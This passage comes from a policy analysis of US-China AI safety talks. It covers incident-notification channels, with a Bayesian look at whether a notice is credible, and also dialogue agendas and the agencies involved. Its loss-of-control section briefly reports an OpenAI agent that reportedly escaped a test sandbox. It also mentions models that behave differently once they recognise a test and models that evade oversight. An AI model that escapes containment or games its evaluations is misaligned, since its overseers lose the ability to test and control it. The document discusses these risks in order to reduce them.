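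A written notice avoids part of this problem because, unlike a telephone call, it can inform someone who is unwilling to respond. Chinese officials would have a strong reason to read about an intrusion into their own ministry, whatever they thought of the sender. The channel may be harder to use when a Chinese model causes the accident, because Chinese officials would then have to admit a failure at home before anyone had accused them of it.

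A duty officer might still read the notice and fail to pass it on to anyone with authority. The sender would learn of this only if the procedure required an acknowledgement.

### Deciding whether to believe it

An attacker could also claim to have made a mistake, so Chinese officials reading the notice about the health ministry would have to decide how much to believe it. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability given new evidence, shows how much the sender's honesty matters.

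The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose an AI-driven intrusion is equally likely to be an accident or an attack. The sender reports 80% of its accidents, but also falsely excuses 20% of its attacks as accidents. Let *p* be the probability of an accident before any message arrives, *r* the share of accidents the sender reports, and *f* the share of attacks it falsely excuses. The vertical bar means "given":

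P(accident | message) = (p × r) / [p × r + (1 − p) × f]

P(accident | silence) = p × (1 − r) / [p × (1 − r) + (1 − p) × (1 − f)]

With these numbers, the first formula gives 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1), or 80%. Suppose there are 100 intrusions, of which 50 are accidents and 50 are attacks. The sender reports 40 of the accidents and falsely calls 10 of the attacks accidents, so 40 of its 50 messages are true. It sends nothing about the other 10 accidents and 40 attacks, so an intrusion with no message has a 20% chance of being an accident.

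The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Chance of accident after a message | Chance of accident after silence |
|---|---|---|
| Sender reports 80% of accidents and falsely excuses 20% of attacks | 80% | 20% |
| Sender falsely excuses 60% of attacks | 57% | 33% |
| Companies tell the sender about only half of their accidents | 67% | 43% |
| Recipient starts out thinking an accident is only 20% likely | 50% | 6% |

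If a sender reports 80% of its accidents (*r*) but also falsely excuses 60% of its attacks as accidents (*f*), a message raises the recipient's estimate of the chance of an accident only from 50% to 57%. That would hardly change a decision about whether to retaliate. For a message to raise the estimate to 95%, the sender could falsely excuse only about 4% of its attacks. The effect depends on the ratio of *r* to *f*, so a message carries no information if the sender is as likely to send it after an attack as after an accident.

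If a channel usually works, silence from Washington after an incident would make an attack look likely to Chinese officials, who could infer very little from silence if there were no channel. In the first case, silence would mislead them after one accident in five. The US government could look guilty of an attack because a company had not told it about an accident.

The third row is relevant to the disagreement between Al-Sayed and the IAPS researchers. Even when companies report only half of their accidents, a message still raises the recipient's estimate of the chance of an accident from 50% to 67%, so a channel would still have some value without better regulation. But the row's figures hold only if the recipient knows how little the companies report. If Chinese officials believed that the US government knew everything its companies did, they would take silence to mean a 20% chance of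 an accident when the true figure was 43%. The US government may therefore need to tell China how its reporting system works, including where it is weak.

Real officials would not have these numbers, because the channel has no track record and the starting probability would depend heavily on the state of relations that week. In *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust*, Xiao (2026) writes that AI is so complex and opaque that each side finds the other's intentions hard to verify. Xiao, deputy director of a security centre at Tsinghua University, also writes that China tends to see trust as a precondition for cooperation, whereas Western governments expect to build it through rules and transparency. A Chinese official who thinks this way may begin closer to the last row than the first.

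The sender's honesty may also change over time. The more Beijing trusts American notices, the more useful a false one becomes to anyone in Washington planning a cyberattack, and the same applies to Chinese notices sent to Washington. A notice is more credible when sending it would put an attacker at a disadvantage.

A notice is more convincing if it arrives before the health ministry has found the intrusion, because the sender has given up secrecy, which few attackers would do. A sender that apologizes only after Beijing has complained gives up much less. Help in ending the intrusion is also convincing, because an attacker would lose the access it had worked to get.

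The company could also share records showing what task it had given the model and when its staff noticed the problem, and Chinese investigators could compare the times with their own logs. A government could forge such records, but it would have to ensure that the company's engineers told the same story for years. A public admission by the company would make the notice somewhat more credible, since it would expose the company to lawsuits and angry customers. Officials might want to withhold much of this evidence to protect secrets, so a government may have to choose between protecting those secrets and sending a convincing notice.

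### Replying, and going over the case later

A useful reply could be very brief. Chinese officials might confirm that they had received the notice and that the ministry had disconnected the server, and say whether the activity had stopped. This would not commit them to accepting that the break-in was an accident. If the two governments had agreed on a form beforehand, a duty officer could probably send the reply at once.

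The two governments have not publicly agreed to anything like this. LaRoche's second complaint, that the two countries have no common understanding of how to respond, matters most here. Washington might send a notice expecting Beijing to wait for more facts, but Beijing might put its cyber forces on alert and demand compensation. Washington could then regret sending the notice and not report the next incident.

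A binding duty to respond seems unlikely. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote in September that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to Stan. Officials could still agree on a non-binding expected response, such as an acknowledgement within an hour and a promise to ask questions before accusing anyone.

The last step is a review after engineers have had time to study what happened. The two sides could compare records, correct the first notice and decide whether the threshold had worked. A review is also the best chance to catch a false excuse, so the prospect of a review discourages lying. But intelligence agencies may refuse to share what they know, and a government that suspects deception may not want to reveal how it found out. The governments have not said whether reviews will take place.

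### The IAPS proposal

The most complete public design comes from IAPS. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose a standing body that would do more than pass on alerts. It would have four functions:

- developing shared definitions and categories for AI risks and incidents
- routinely sharing information on AI risks, incidents and each country's own rules
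- setting up procedures for notifying each other of incidents
- consulting after an incident and reviewing it

A coordinating group would oversee several subgroups and report to representatives whom the two governments appoint, much as the presidents appointed the co-chairs of the Strategic and Economic Dialogue (S&ED). The subgroups would include technical officials, people from industry, and military and civilian cyber security representatives. For incidents involving military AI in the physical world, such as a drone malfunctioning near a Chinese ship, Godek and Elmgren would adapt channels the two militaries already have, including the Defense Telephone Link.

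The body would be introduced in phases. A sensible first step would be to agree on what an incident is, because officials can't write a notification procedure without a definition. Reviews would come last, because officials have nothing to review until someone has sent a notice. A simple alert link could still open early with a rough definition, which officials could improve as cases came in.

The proposal covers most of the gaps that LaRoche identifies, since its first function deals with criteria and its third could settle how to respond. It addresses deception less fully, although reviews would help. It also can't make companies report accidents, but including industry representatives in the subgroups might at least help officials understand why companies don't.

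Godek and Elmgren model the body on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA). They argue that Washington and Beijing can keep such talks going when the meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides see some value in them. The last condition probably matters most, since China cancelled the MMCA meetings in 2022 even though they were regular and had a narrow subject.

Elmgren and Koh had earlier wanted civilian agencies to run the channel because political disputes so easily disrupt military contacts. The fuller proposal includes the military, with good reason, since armed forces also use AI and a military commander may have to decide whether an intrusion is an attack. But if the military and civilian subgroups depend on the same coordinating group, a dispute over Taiwan could stop notices about a statistics server. The governments could reduce this risk by letting the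 civilian duty officers keep sending notices whenever the rest of the body is suspended.

Xiao supports limited cooperation on technical subjects that are not very politically sensitive, including exchanges of information about AI failures and accidents. The Australian and Philadelphia cases would be good practice because both are already public and neither happened in China. Officials could draft the notice each case would have required and see where their forms and definitions differ.

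## What the wider AI talks could cover

The AI incident channel is for things that have already gone wrong. The AI Dialogue could deal with risks earlier, but the two governments have settled very little of its agenda. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has named two subjects, testing models before release and keeping human judgement in charge. In September, Xiao (2026) complained in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that Beijing had not published a clear agenda of its own, leaving Americans to suggest many of the subjects.

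### Worries the two countries share

The easiest subjects to start with are probably those that already worry both countries. In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) compared 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, including regulations, technical standards and company papers. They left out international declarations to see what each country tells its own people. They sorted 430 passages by the risk or policy discussed, and two of the researchers graded how closely the countries agreed on each.

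A comparison of American and Chinese documents found strong agreement on two risks: unreliable systems and users who know too little about how a system works. Agreement on dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone build a weapon, was only moderate. A Chinese state-linked institute tested models for hazardous chemicals, but treated the subject as forbidden content, in the same category as gambling and pornography. In the American documents, the question was how much a model adds to what an attacker could already find online.

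The documents date from April 2024 or earlier, and 161 of the 189 American passages came from the executive branch, many of them from an order by Joe Biden that is no longer in force. Chinese practice has also changed since then. *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026) reports that the Shanghai AI Lab now runs its own tests for extreme risks, and that Anthropic cofounder Jack Clark said the lab's results were similar to his company's. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) cites a finding that the lab's tests are converging with American and British ones.

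Shared worries don't guarantee productive talks. In *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, Kimmel asked seven former US officials who had taken part in talks with China, and six people involved in unofficial AI safety talks, to rate twelve subjects for value and feasibility. The former officials gave only two subjects a better than even chance of productive talks: nuclear risk, and using new models to fix flaws in open-source software. When Kimmel combined value and feasibility, weapons threats, biosecurity controls, non-state actors and nuclear risk ranked highest. A poll of thirteen people, found through personal contacts and referrals, can't give a reliable ranking. But the former officials were more pessimistic than the AI safety group on nearly every subject, and their experience of talks with China makes that a useful warning.

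### Testing models before release

Companies use "red teams", people who try to make a model misbehave before customers use it. Singer suggests that the two countries compare how they organise these teams. For example, American officials might explain how long a red team works on a model and whether it retests the model after an update, without sharing the questions it asks.

China would gain from AI safety research, a field that is older in the United States. The United States would gain safer Chinese models, which people anywhere can use, and could learn from Chinese regulators. Sheehan (2026) points out in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* that China already requires companies to register and test models, and thinks this has not dramatically slowed innovation.

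Sharing a good test for a harmful ability is dangerous because the test also shows a developer how to improve that ability. Singer would therefore withhold both the prompts that testers use to extract sensitive data and any specialist biological knowledge fed into models.

### Keeping weapons knowledge from third parties

If a terrorist group used a Chinese model to design a virus, the resulting epidemic could reach the United States, just as one designed with an American model could reach China. The two governments could compare how they check that a model refuses dangerous requests. Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* suggests exchanging red-teaming methods for biological and chemical weapons. Both countries would benefit, though a very detailed list of what models must refuse would be a guide to the most dangerous steps.

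Xiao also thinks misuse by non-state actors, in which he would include cyberattacks, offers the clearest opportunity for early cooperation. The two sides could agree on categories of infrastructure to protect and draw up voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable AI-enabled cyber activities. This would be harder than cooperation on biology because both governments run their own hacking operations. A list that covered only criminals would avoid that problem, but investigators often can't tell at first whether a criminal or a government is responsible for an attack.

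### Human control of military systems

The two presidents have already agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, so officials could next discuss the software that advises the people making that decision. They could compare how they test early warning systems, or define which decisions a person must always make. These talks would give each side less reason to fear that the other's machines might start a war by mistake. But a frank account of where warning software fails, or how quickly commanders can overrule it, would also help an enemy plan an attack.

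McGuire, who led US-China AI policy on Biden's National Security Council, doubts that the nuclear promise will extend to other weapons. McGuire's *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* calls nuclear weapons "likely a class of one", because neither country would willingly give up the advantages of AI elsewhere in its armed forces. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, say the two sides negotiated only the timing and setting of the nuclear announcement, since each already favoured the policy for its own reasons. If so, further promises are likely only where both militaries already want restraint.

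China Books Review's *Before parity* proposes extending the principle of human control to biosecurity threats that AI makes worse. For instance, an automated laboratory might need a person's approval before making a dangerous virus. This may be easier to agree on than rules for drones, because neither military would have to give up a weapon it openly wants.

### Models that anyone can download

Most Chinese developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone can then run the model privately and remove its safeguards. MacCarthy and Schonander call the security of these models an unsolved technical problem that would benefit from joint work. Researchers could share methods for making safeguards harder to remove or for testing what a model can do without them.

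The United States would gain a great deal from talks about openly published models, because Chinese ones are so widely available. China also has reason to worry, since criminals inside the country can download the same models. The main risk is that American officials would use the talks to press China to stop publishing its models. Beijing would see this as an attempt to hold back its industry, which relies on open models to win users abroad. The request would also be awkward because the Trump administration encourages American companies to publish models.

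China may restrict its best models anyway. Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China Can Step Back* reports that China is moving towards requiring developers to keep them closed and limit them to approved users. In June 2026, the US government similarly ordered Anthropic to restrict foreign access to its Fable and Mythos models. It has since lifted the controls on Fable 5, but still limits the more capable Mythos 5 to approved American users. MacCarthy and Schonander would leave Chinese access to such models off the agenda, even though it could help Chinese institutions defend their networks.

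### Loss of control

At a Brookings event in October, Matt Sheehan suggested two technical subjects, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026): how to test systems that may behave differently once they recognise a test, and how to build closed test environments ("sandboxes") that actually contain a model. Xiao describes a case where both were relevant. An OpenAI agent reportedly escaped during testing into an environment run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped to contain it.

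Companies have less reason to keep methods for controlling AI models secret, because they gain nothing if a rival's model escapes. IAPS's *Topics for Track IIs* identifies several such methods that should do little to make models more powerful, including ways to detect hazardous behaviour and to stop systems from seeking excessive influence. However, militaries are more likely to put a model into a weapon if engineers can control it.

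The two governments may also mean different things by "control". In July Xi called for AI that is "secure and controllable". Kimmel warns that such words can refer to protecting users or to protecting Chinese technology from foreign threats. Siddiqui and colleagues studied documents from 2024 and earlier and found some concern in the Chinese ones about models copying themselves or evading human oversight, but far more in the American ones. Officials would do better to start with a specific failure, such as a model escaping from a sandbox, than with a general statement about control.

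### When safety research makes models stronger

A safety method can also improve a rival's AI. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) gives examples. Developers train models on human ratings to make them behave better, but the same method can teach a model Communist Party ideology. Tests of a model's hacking ability can be used to train models to hack. Research into how models work internally has occasionally led to more efficient designs, which would be especially useful to Chinese companies short of chips.

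Making a technology safer can also lead people to take more risks with it. In the early 1960s, the United States shared basic designs for locks that prevent unauthorised nuclear launches with the Soviet Union. It later withheld this technology from Pakistan, partly because American officials feared that Pakistan would keep better-protected weapons at higher readiness. By the same logic, China might use AI in more dangerous settings if its systems were more reliable.

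Sheehan would accept some of this risk. If a technique made a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable, he would probably want even an adversary to use it. The principle is sensible, but researchers usually can't measure either figure in advance. Another argument for accepting the risk is that Chinese researchers will find most of the same techniques anyway. RAND responds that even a few months' delay could matter if AI progress speeds up.

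*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) considers whether joint work in four areas of research might advance AI in general, help a rival catch up, expose secrets or give a partner a chance to do harm. The table combines the first two of these risks.

| Area of joint work | Could it make models stronger? | Could it expose secrets? | Could a partner do harm? |
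|---|---|---|---|
| Verification (ways to check claims about a model or data centre) | Mostly no | Yes, if inspectors see hardware or security systems | Yes, by hiding a flaw that lets it cheat |
| Protocols and good practice | Very unlikely | Little, if they record what both sides already know | Not directly, but it could bend standards in its favour |
| Shared computers and software | Possibly | Possibly, if they build on national systems | Yes, through misuse or hidden access |
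| Evaluations (tests of a model's abilities) | Yes, if they share ways to draw out its best performance | Yes, on subjects such as hacking | More in joint tests than in shared question sets |

They conclude that verification and protocols are easier to share than computers or evaluations. This is expert judgement, not an experimental result, but it is awkward for the AI Dialogue because Bessent and several American analysts want to start with testing. The two governments could get around the problem by treating testing as a matter of protocol. They could compare when a company should test, who should check the results and what should delay a release, while keeping the most sensitive tests to themselves. RAND likewise considers risk management and incident reporting safer subjects than technical research. It adds that the United States could learn from China about incident reporting, because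 all three Chinese AI regulations in force in January 2025 required it in some form.

### Four designs for the talks

MacCarthy and Schonander want technical talks in which neither side gives anything up in return for action by the other. Government experts would meet often to discuss a short list of risks, such as cyberattacks, weapons and unreliable systems that could damage critical infrastructure. Red lines and limits on releasing models could come later, once the two sides had built some trust.

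They borrow part of this approach from Sheehan, who calls it "AI safety in parallel". Each country would reduce risks because its own security requires it, whatever the other does. The talks would help each side improve its methods and see what the other is doing, since leaders who know nothing about a rival's safeguards will assume the worst. Sheehan does not expect Americans to take Chinese promises on trust, but thinks detailed discussion often shows whether officials have thought seriously about a risk. That seems right, although a well-informed official may still have little influence over what companies do.

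Paul Triolo, an industry analyst whom MacCarthy and Schonander quote, thinks the dialogue could set up a "crisis management mechanism". The two governments would define red lines for AI-enabled cyber operations, biosecurity, military escalation by autonomous systems, the theft of models and use by third parties. Each side would then know which actions the other considered intolerable, which it might not learn from parallel action. But red lines also require some agreement about what happened and who did it. MacCarthy and Schonander think this is too much to expect from the next phase of talks.

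McGuire ultimately wants an agreement that puts some limits on China's AI development and perhaps modest ones on American AI. He doubts China would accept or keep such an agreement now, so he would combine narrow talks on safety with "maximum pressure" on chips. He wrote before the May summit that China was eight months behind and that much tighter controls could widen the gap to 18 or 24 months. Beijing would then fear American AI enough to accept limits on both sides, and would expect Washington to catch and punish cheating.

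This plan depends on China becoming more cautious as it falls further behind. AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* argues that chip controls have slowed China but only postpone the day it catches up. It also warns that Beijing might cut corners on safety if it saw American AI as a threat to Communist Party rule. Bloomberg Intelligence figures quoted by China Daily put the best Chinese models about 3% behind American ones on benchmark scores in October, down from 15% earlier in the year. McGuire would reply that the existing controls have too many loopholes to be a fair test. But the US-Soviet precedent is also discouraging for his plan, because rough equality between the two sides helped make treaties with limits possible.

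Some Americans want to discuss limits without first trying to widen the gap. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for "pacing the frontier", which means slowing AI development so that safety research can catch up. According to *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), other American AI leaders supported him, and more than 1,300 computer scientists urged the US government to support international work on the tools this would need. In *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the Center for American Progress called for the two governments to take up the idea in September.

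*Cooperating against Catastrophe* also uses game theory to study when profit-seeking firms would slow down without government intervention. In its model, two evenly matched firms both pause if their AI is not too far ahead of safety, but race once it is too far ahead. Although the model covers companies rather than governments, it suggests that talks about limits may have a better chance early on, and that neither side needs a large lead first. James Lewis, who has negotiated with China, told the Brookings event that arms control was the wrong framework at this stage because the two countries see the risks differently and lack the data to negotiate it.

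### What Chinese scholars want from the talks

Xiao, of Tsinghua University, favours an exchange much like the one MacCarthy and Schonander describe, but with a broader agenda. It would cover misuse, malfunctions and social effects, such as AI's impact on children, jobs and education. Xiao thinks the social subjects may be the least politically sensitive, so the governments could use them to show goodwill. But discussing these subjects would do little to prevent a catastrophe and could easily leave no time for harder questions.

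Xiao proposes a joint technical working group on AI malfunctions, which would meet regularly. The article's complaints are mostly about American conduct outside the meetings. Xiao objects that Washington asks to discuss shared risks while treating Chinese AI as a threat, and wants both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue.

Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), by three research assistants, calls chips the most "readily verifiable test of both sides' sincerity" in the AI talks. It also interprets Bessent's plan to spread American values through AI rules as a contest over who writes those rules. These are academics' views, but Chinese officials also raised chips in Geneva.

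### Could either side trade safety for chips?

The US Commerce Department issued new chip restrictions on 16 November 2026, three days before the Shenzhen meeting. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026), they require licences for data centres that serve Chinese companies and for exports of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, which Washington considers likely routes for smuggling to China.

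China's foreign ministry said the restrictions ran counter to "common understandings reached by the two sides" (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026). The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026).

China had proposed its own export controls a month earlier, in October. The draft covers 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). It would restrict deploying some models overseas but not access to them through websites or apps, and it exempts technology that is already public. China's commerce ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse. Both governments can therefore describe export controls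 as safety measures, which makes it harder to discuss safety and export controls separately. The draft could also affect the talks directly if a Chinese laboratory needed permission to share an unpublished testing method with Americans, so it would be easier to start with published methods.

Singer, Sheehan, McGuire, and MacCarthy and Schonander all reject a deal in which the United States would offer China more chips in return for stricter testing there. McGuire also wants tighter chip controls alongside the talks. Sheehan gives the most persuasive reason for rejecting the deal, which is that making AI safe takes sustained effort, and a government that does it only as a concession will do it badly.

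The exchange would also be uneven, because China could count the chips as they arrived, but American officials would struggle to check how carefully a Chinese company had tested a model. If China later relaxed its tests, the United States could stop future sales but could not take back the chips already delivered.

Beijing may not want the chips on offer anyway. As of May, according to Fudan University, Washington had approved about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips each, but Nvidia had not delivered any. American rules gave the US government a share of the revenue and required the chips to pass through the United States for testing, which raised Chinese fears of tampering. China is unlikely to accept "conditional approval" in place of fair market access, according to the Fudan paper. A deal that added safety conditions would probably meet the same objection.

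A complete separation will be difficult, however. Kimmel wants export controls to stay in the economic talks, but Bessent leads both those talks and the American side of the AI talks. China could also suspend the AI talks in protest at a chip rule without proposing any trade. China did not publicly do so in November. There appears to have been no separate round of talks that month, but neither government appears to have blamed the chip rule for this.

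Xiao's request to avoid new restrictions just before a meeting is a much smaller form of linkage. Washington could delay an announcement by two weeks without giving up the policy. Critics such as Mike Gallagher would call even this a concession made to get a meeting, and they would have a point if meetings became so frequent that they left no time to announce new controls.

### Do the talks help spies or slow the leader?

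Sceptics worry that each side will use safety talks to study the other's weaknesses, but one American supporter of the talks gives this as a reason to hold them. Jeannette Chu, a former export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing, said they would give Washington "visibility into where China is going", including its vulnerabilities and how to exploit them (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). Chinese officials who read this might reasonably tell their delegates to say very little.

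Some openness about safety testing is useful to both sides. A Chinese laboratory loses little by telling American officials that it tests for loss of control, and doing so might ease the pressure to race. Revealing which tests its model fails would be much more damaging. The two sides could discuss flaws that developers have already fixed and leave out current ones.

The other worry is that talks will slow the leading country. McGuire says Beijing sees safety talks as a way to get the technology it needs to catch up. Kimmel reports a related argument that China can drag out negotiations to delay changes it dislikes. But Kimmel also says Beijing may see proposed limits as a covert way to contain its rise, so each country may suspect the other of using safety as an excuse to hold it back.

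A technical exchange largely avoids this problem because it doesn't require either side to slow down. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the plan Bessent described in November contains no commitment to slow down. But if Amodei is right that safety research needs more time, the lack of one is also the exchange's main weakness. Better testing may show that a model is dangerous without giving either government enough reason to delay it while the other carries on.

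## Who would have to take part: agencies, companies and unofficial experts

Even a modest exchange about testing needs people who can examine a frontier model and people who can act on what they find. In both countries these are mostly different people, a problem that Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* calls the "expertise-authority gap". A government needs to be able to test models, judge what they mean for national security and industry, conduct diplomacy, and get decisions from top leaders. Both governments have these abilities, but neither has a single agency with all of them.

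Presidents can still reach agreements despite the gap, as Biden and Xi did in Lima. The Asia Society claims only that a leader's endorsement "produces a channel rather than a process" if no agency can follow it up. What has happened since September fits this claim, but mistrust could explain it equally well, and the Asia Society accepts that mistrust remains fundamental. The gap also matters less when the person in charge can quickly get an answer from an expert, just as presidents negotiated over nuclear warheads without being able to build one.

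### The American agencies

The US government's largest group of frontier-model testers works at a small centre in the Commerce Department. The centre began as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI have agreed to let it test their advanced models, but the agreements are voluntary. The centre gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

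| American body | What it could bring | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Treasury | Access to Trump and regular contact with China's trade negotiators | Small staff and little history in AI policy |
| Commerce (CAISSI) | The most experience of testing frontier models | Cannot block a release and has no permanent head |
| National Security Agency (NSA) | Deep knowledge of cyber attack and defence | Spies on China, so an awkward partner for early talks |
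| Energy Department | Classified tests for nuclear and radiological risks | Much of what it knows is secret |
| State Department | Diplomats and a bureau that handles arms control and escalation | Its role in the Geneva talks ended with the Biden administration |
| White House cyber and science offices | Coordination between agencies | Neither specialises in testing models |

The Energy Department is easy to overlook. Since April 2024, its nuclear security agency and national laboratories have used a Top Secret setting to test Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological proliferation risks. They also worked with Anthropic on safeguards that detect dangerous nuclear requests, and are sharing the method with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. American officials could discuss that method with China much more easily than the test results.

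An executive order of 2 June 2026 gave the security agencies a larger part in testing. It directs them to build a classified test of models' hacking abilities with CAISSI, and encourages companies to provide access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. Because the test's threshold is secret, American delegates could not tell their Chinese counterparts exactly which abilities would worry the US government.

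Trump rearranged the leadership again in October by announcing a "Super Intelligence Force". The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission head it (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). Its members include Vice President JD Vance and Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Clayton also became the administration's "AI czar", responsible for coordinating federal efforts to keep the American lead.

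According to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), the administration also planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to the science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. Two former officials said the centre's officials had begun reporting informally to a White House office by early November.

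This may narrow the gap, because the testers are now closer to the people who decide. But critics told ABC News that the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings. That would be a problem in talks with China, since a test result is persuasive only if the testers were free to reach a different one. The centre has also stopped publishing its evaluations, so Chinese experts have less evidence of how the centre works.

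### The Chinese agencies

China has more formal power over its AI companies than the United States has over its own. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, requires generative AI services to clear a registration process and developers of large models to submit security assessments. But much of its work is controlling what people can read online. Its head since 2018, Zhuang Rongwen, is also a deputy head of the Communist Party's Propaganda Department. A CAC official could explain how China makes companies comply, but might know much less about whether a model could escape its operators' control.

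| Chinese body | What it could bring | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign ministry | Experience of international AI talks | Cannot assess models itself or direct stronger ministries |
| Internet regulator (CAC) | Power over which AI services may operate | Strong focus on political content |
| Industry ministry | Technical standards and ties to manufacturers | Also responsible for helping the industry grow |
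| Science ministry | Research funding and some experience of AI safety summits | Deals mainly with research policy |
| State planning agency | Influence over AI investment and data centres | Not mainly a technical agency |
| Security and police ministries | Knowledge of cyber threats and powers of enforcement | Unlikely to be open with American officials |
| Armed forces (PLA) | Knowledge of military AI | Report through a separate chain of command |
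| CnAISDA | Access to leading safety researchers | No authority to negotiate |

China's closest equivalent to CAISI is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which Chinese institutions launched in February 2025. It is a network of existing institutions, including Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Lab. The association does not test models itself, though some members do. One member, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, is on the US Entity List, which restricts American exports to it, so even inviting its researchers could be awkward. The Asia Society hopes the AI Dialogue will push Beijing to concentrate testing in a few of these institutions and give them more power.

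In July 2026 Beijing was still deciding which ministries would send officials. One person familiar with the preparations said it wanted technical rather than political discussions, according to AsiaOne's *US, China to hold AI talks in September, sources say* (2026). Vice Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side at the talks in New York that September, Xinhua reported. His portfolio is finance, domestic commerce and trade with the United States. Ding Xuexiang, a more senior vice premier, oversees science and technology, and Xi Jinping's chief of staff, Cai Qi, helps run the party commission above the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). Carrying out any promise He Lifeng made about AI could therefore depend on Ding and Cai, who may never meet US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

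Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), China's official account of the September summit, names no agency for either the AI Dialogue or the incident channel. It lists both separately from the economic and trade consultations, so Beijing may want to keep the option of giving them to another ministry. Neither government seems to have named a permanent team by early December.

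According to the same list, the two armed forces agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible. The memorandum could provide a separate channel for communicating about incidents involving military AI.

### Talks led from the Treasury

Bessent leads the American side because he already handled China. A senior official called him and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer "the point guys on China" (Curi and Caputo, 2026, *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says*).

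There are good reasons for choosing Bessent, who is close to Trump and meets He Lifeng regularly. He also helped calm relations between Anthropic and the administration after the company fell out with the Pentagon, and people familiar with his work say AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure trust him. A company might tell him about an embarrassing accident that it would hesitate to report to a regulator. Starting from trade may also get Beijing's attention, as American security officials hoped when the S&ED began in 2009.

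But the Treasury has never been central to AI policy, and the Asia Society expects Bessent's small staff to struggle to coordinate all the agencies that want to take part in the talks. Other senior officials could also claim a role. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick led AI discussions at a G20 meeting in September, and Clayton now coordinates domestic AI policy. The S&ED's co-chairs had a mandate to coordinate agencies, but Trump doesn't appear to have published one for Bessent on AI.

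Bessent can borrow experts from other departments for a scheduled meeting. The incident channel is harder to staff, because Beijing might send the Treasury an urgent question that only the NSA or an Energy Department laboratory could answer. If the Treasury ran the channel, it would need a list of people it could call at any hour for each kind of incident, and those people would need permission to answer.

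The trade connection also brings trade disputes into the AI talks. When an interviewer asked Bessent about the planned AI talks in July, he complained that many Chinese models carried "watermarks" of American ones, which would suggest that their developers had copied from American systems. According to AsiaOne, Washington was then holding off on adding the Chinese AI company DeepSeek and more than 100 other firms to a trade blacklist, to avoid worsening relations. Chinese officials could reasonably wonder whether Bessent would use what they told him about a model's faults in the next trade argument.

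Separating the talks from trade might not keep them going, though. American officials kept export controls off the agenda in Geneva in 2024, and those talks still ended after one round. Bessent could remain in charge while technical officials met on their own schedule. A trade dispute might then delay his meetings without cancelling theirs, although Beijing could still stop both.

### Staff turnover

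CAISI's leadership also changes too often for a Chinese official to have a regular counterpart there. At least three people ran the centre between April and July 2026. The White House forced out Collin Burns after four days because he had been a researcher at Anthropic. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned after three months (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Arvind Raman, who heads the centre's parent institute, has been acting director since then.

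Burns's removal points to a wider problem. Many people who know how to test frontier models learned to do it at the companies that build them. Disqualifying people for working at an unpopular company leaves the government with fewer experts to choose from, but if it accepts them, critics can ask whose interests they represent.

In June the House Science Committee advanced a bill to establish the centre in law and authorise its funding, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported. This would make the centre harder to abolish, but it would not keep a director in the job. Agencies could reduce the disruption when directors change by giving career staff the routine contact with China and keeping written records of what each side meant by the terms it used.

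### How companies could take part

The companies have most of the information about their models, and the US government mostly has to ask them for it. In September Trump asked leading AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, but his administration has not said how it will check whether they comply.

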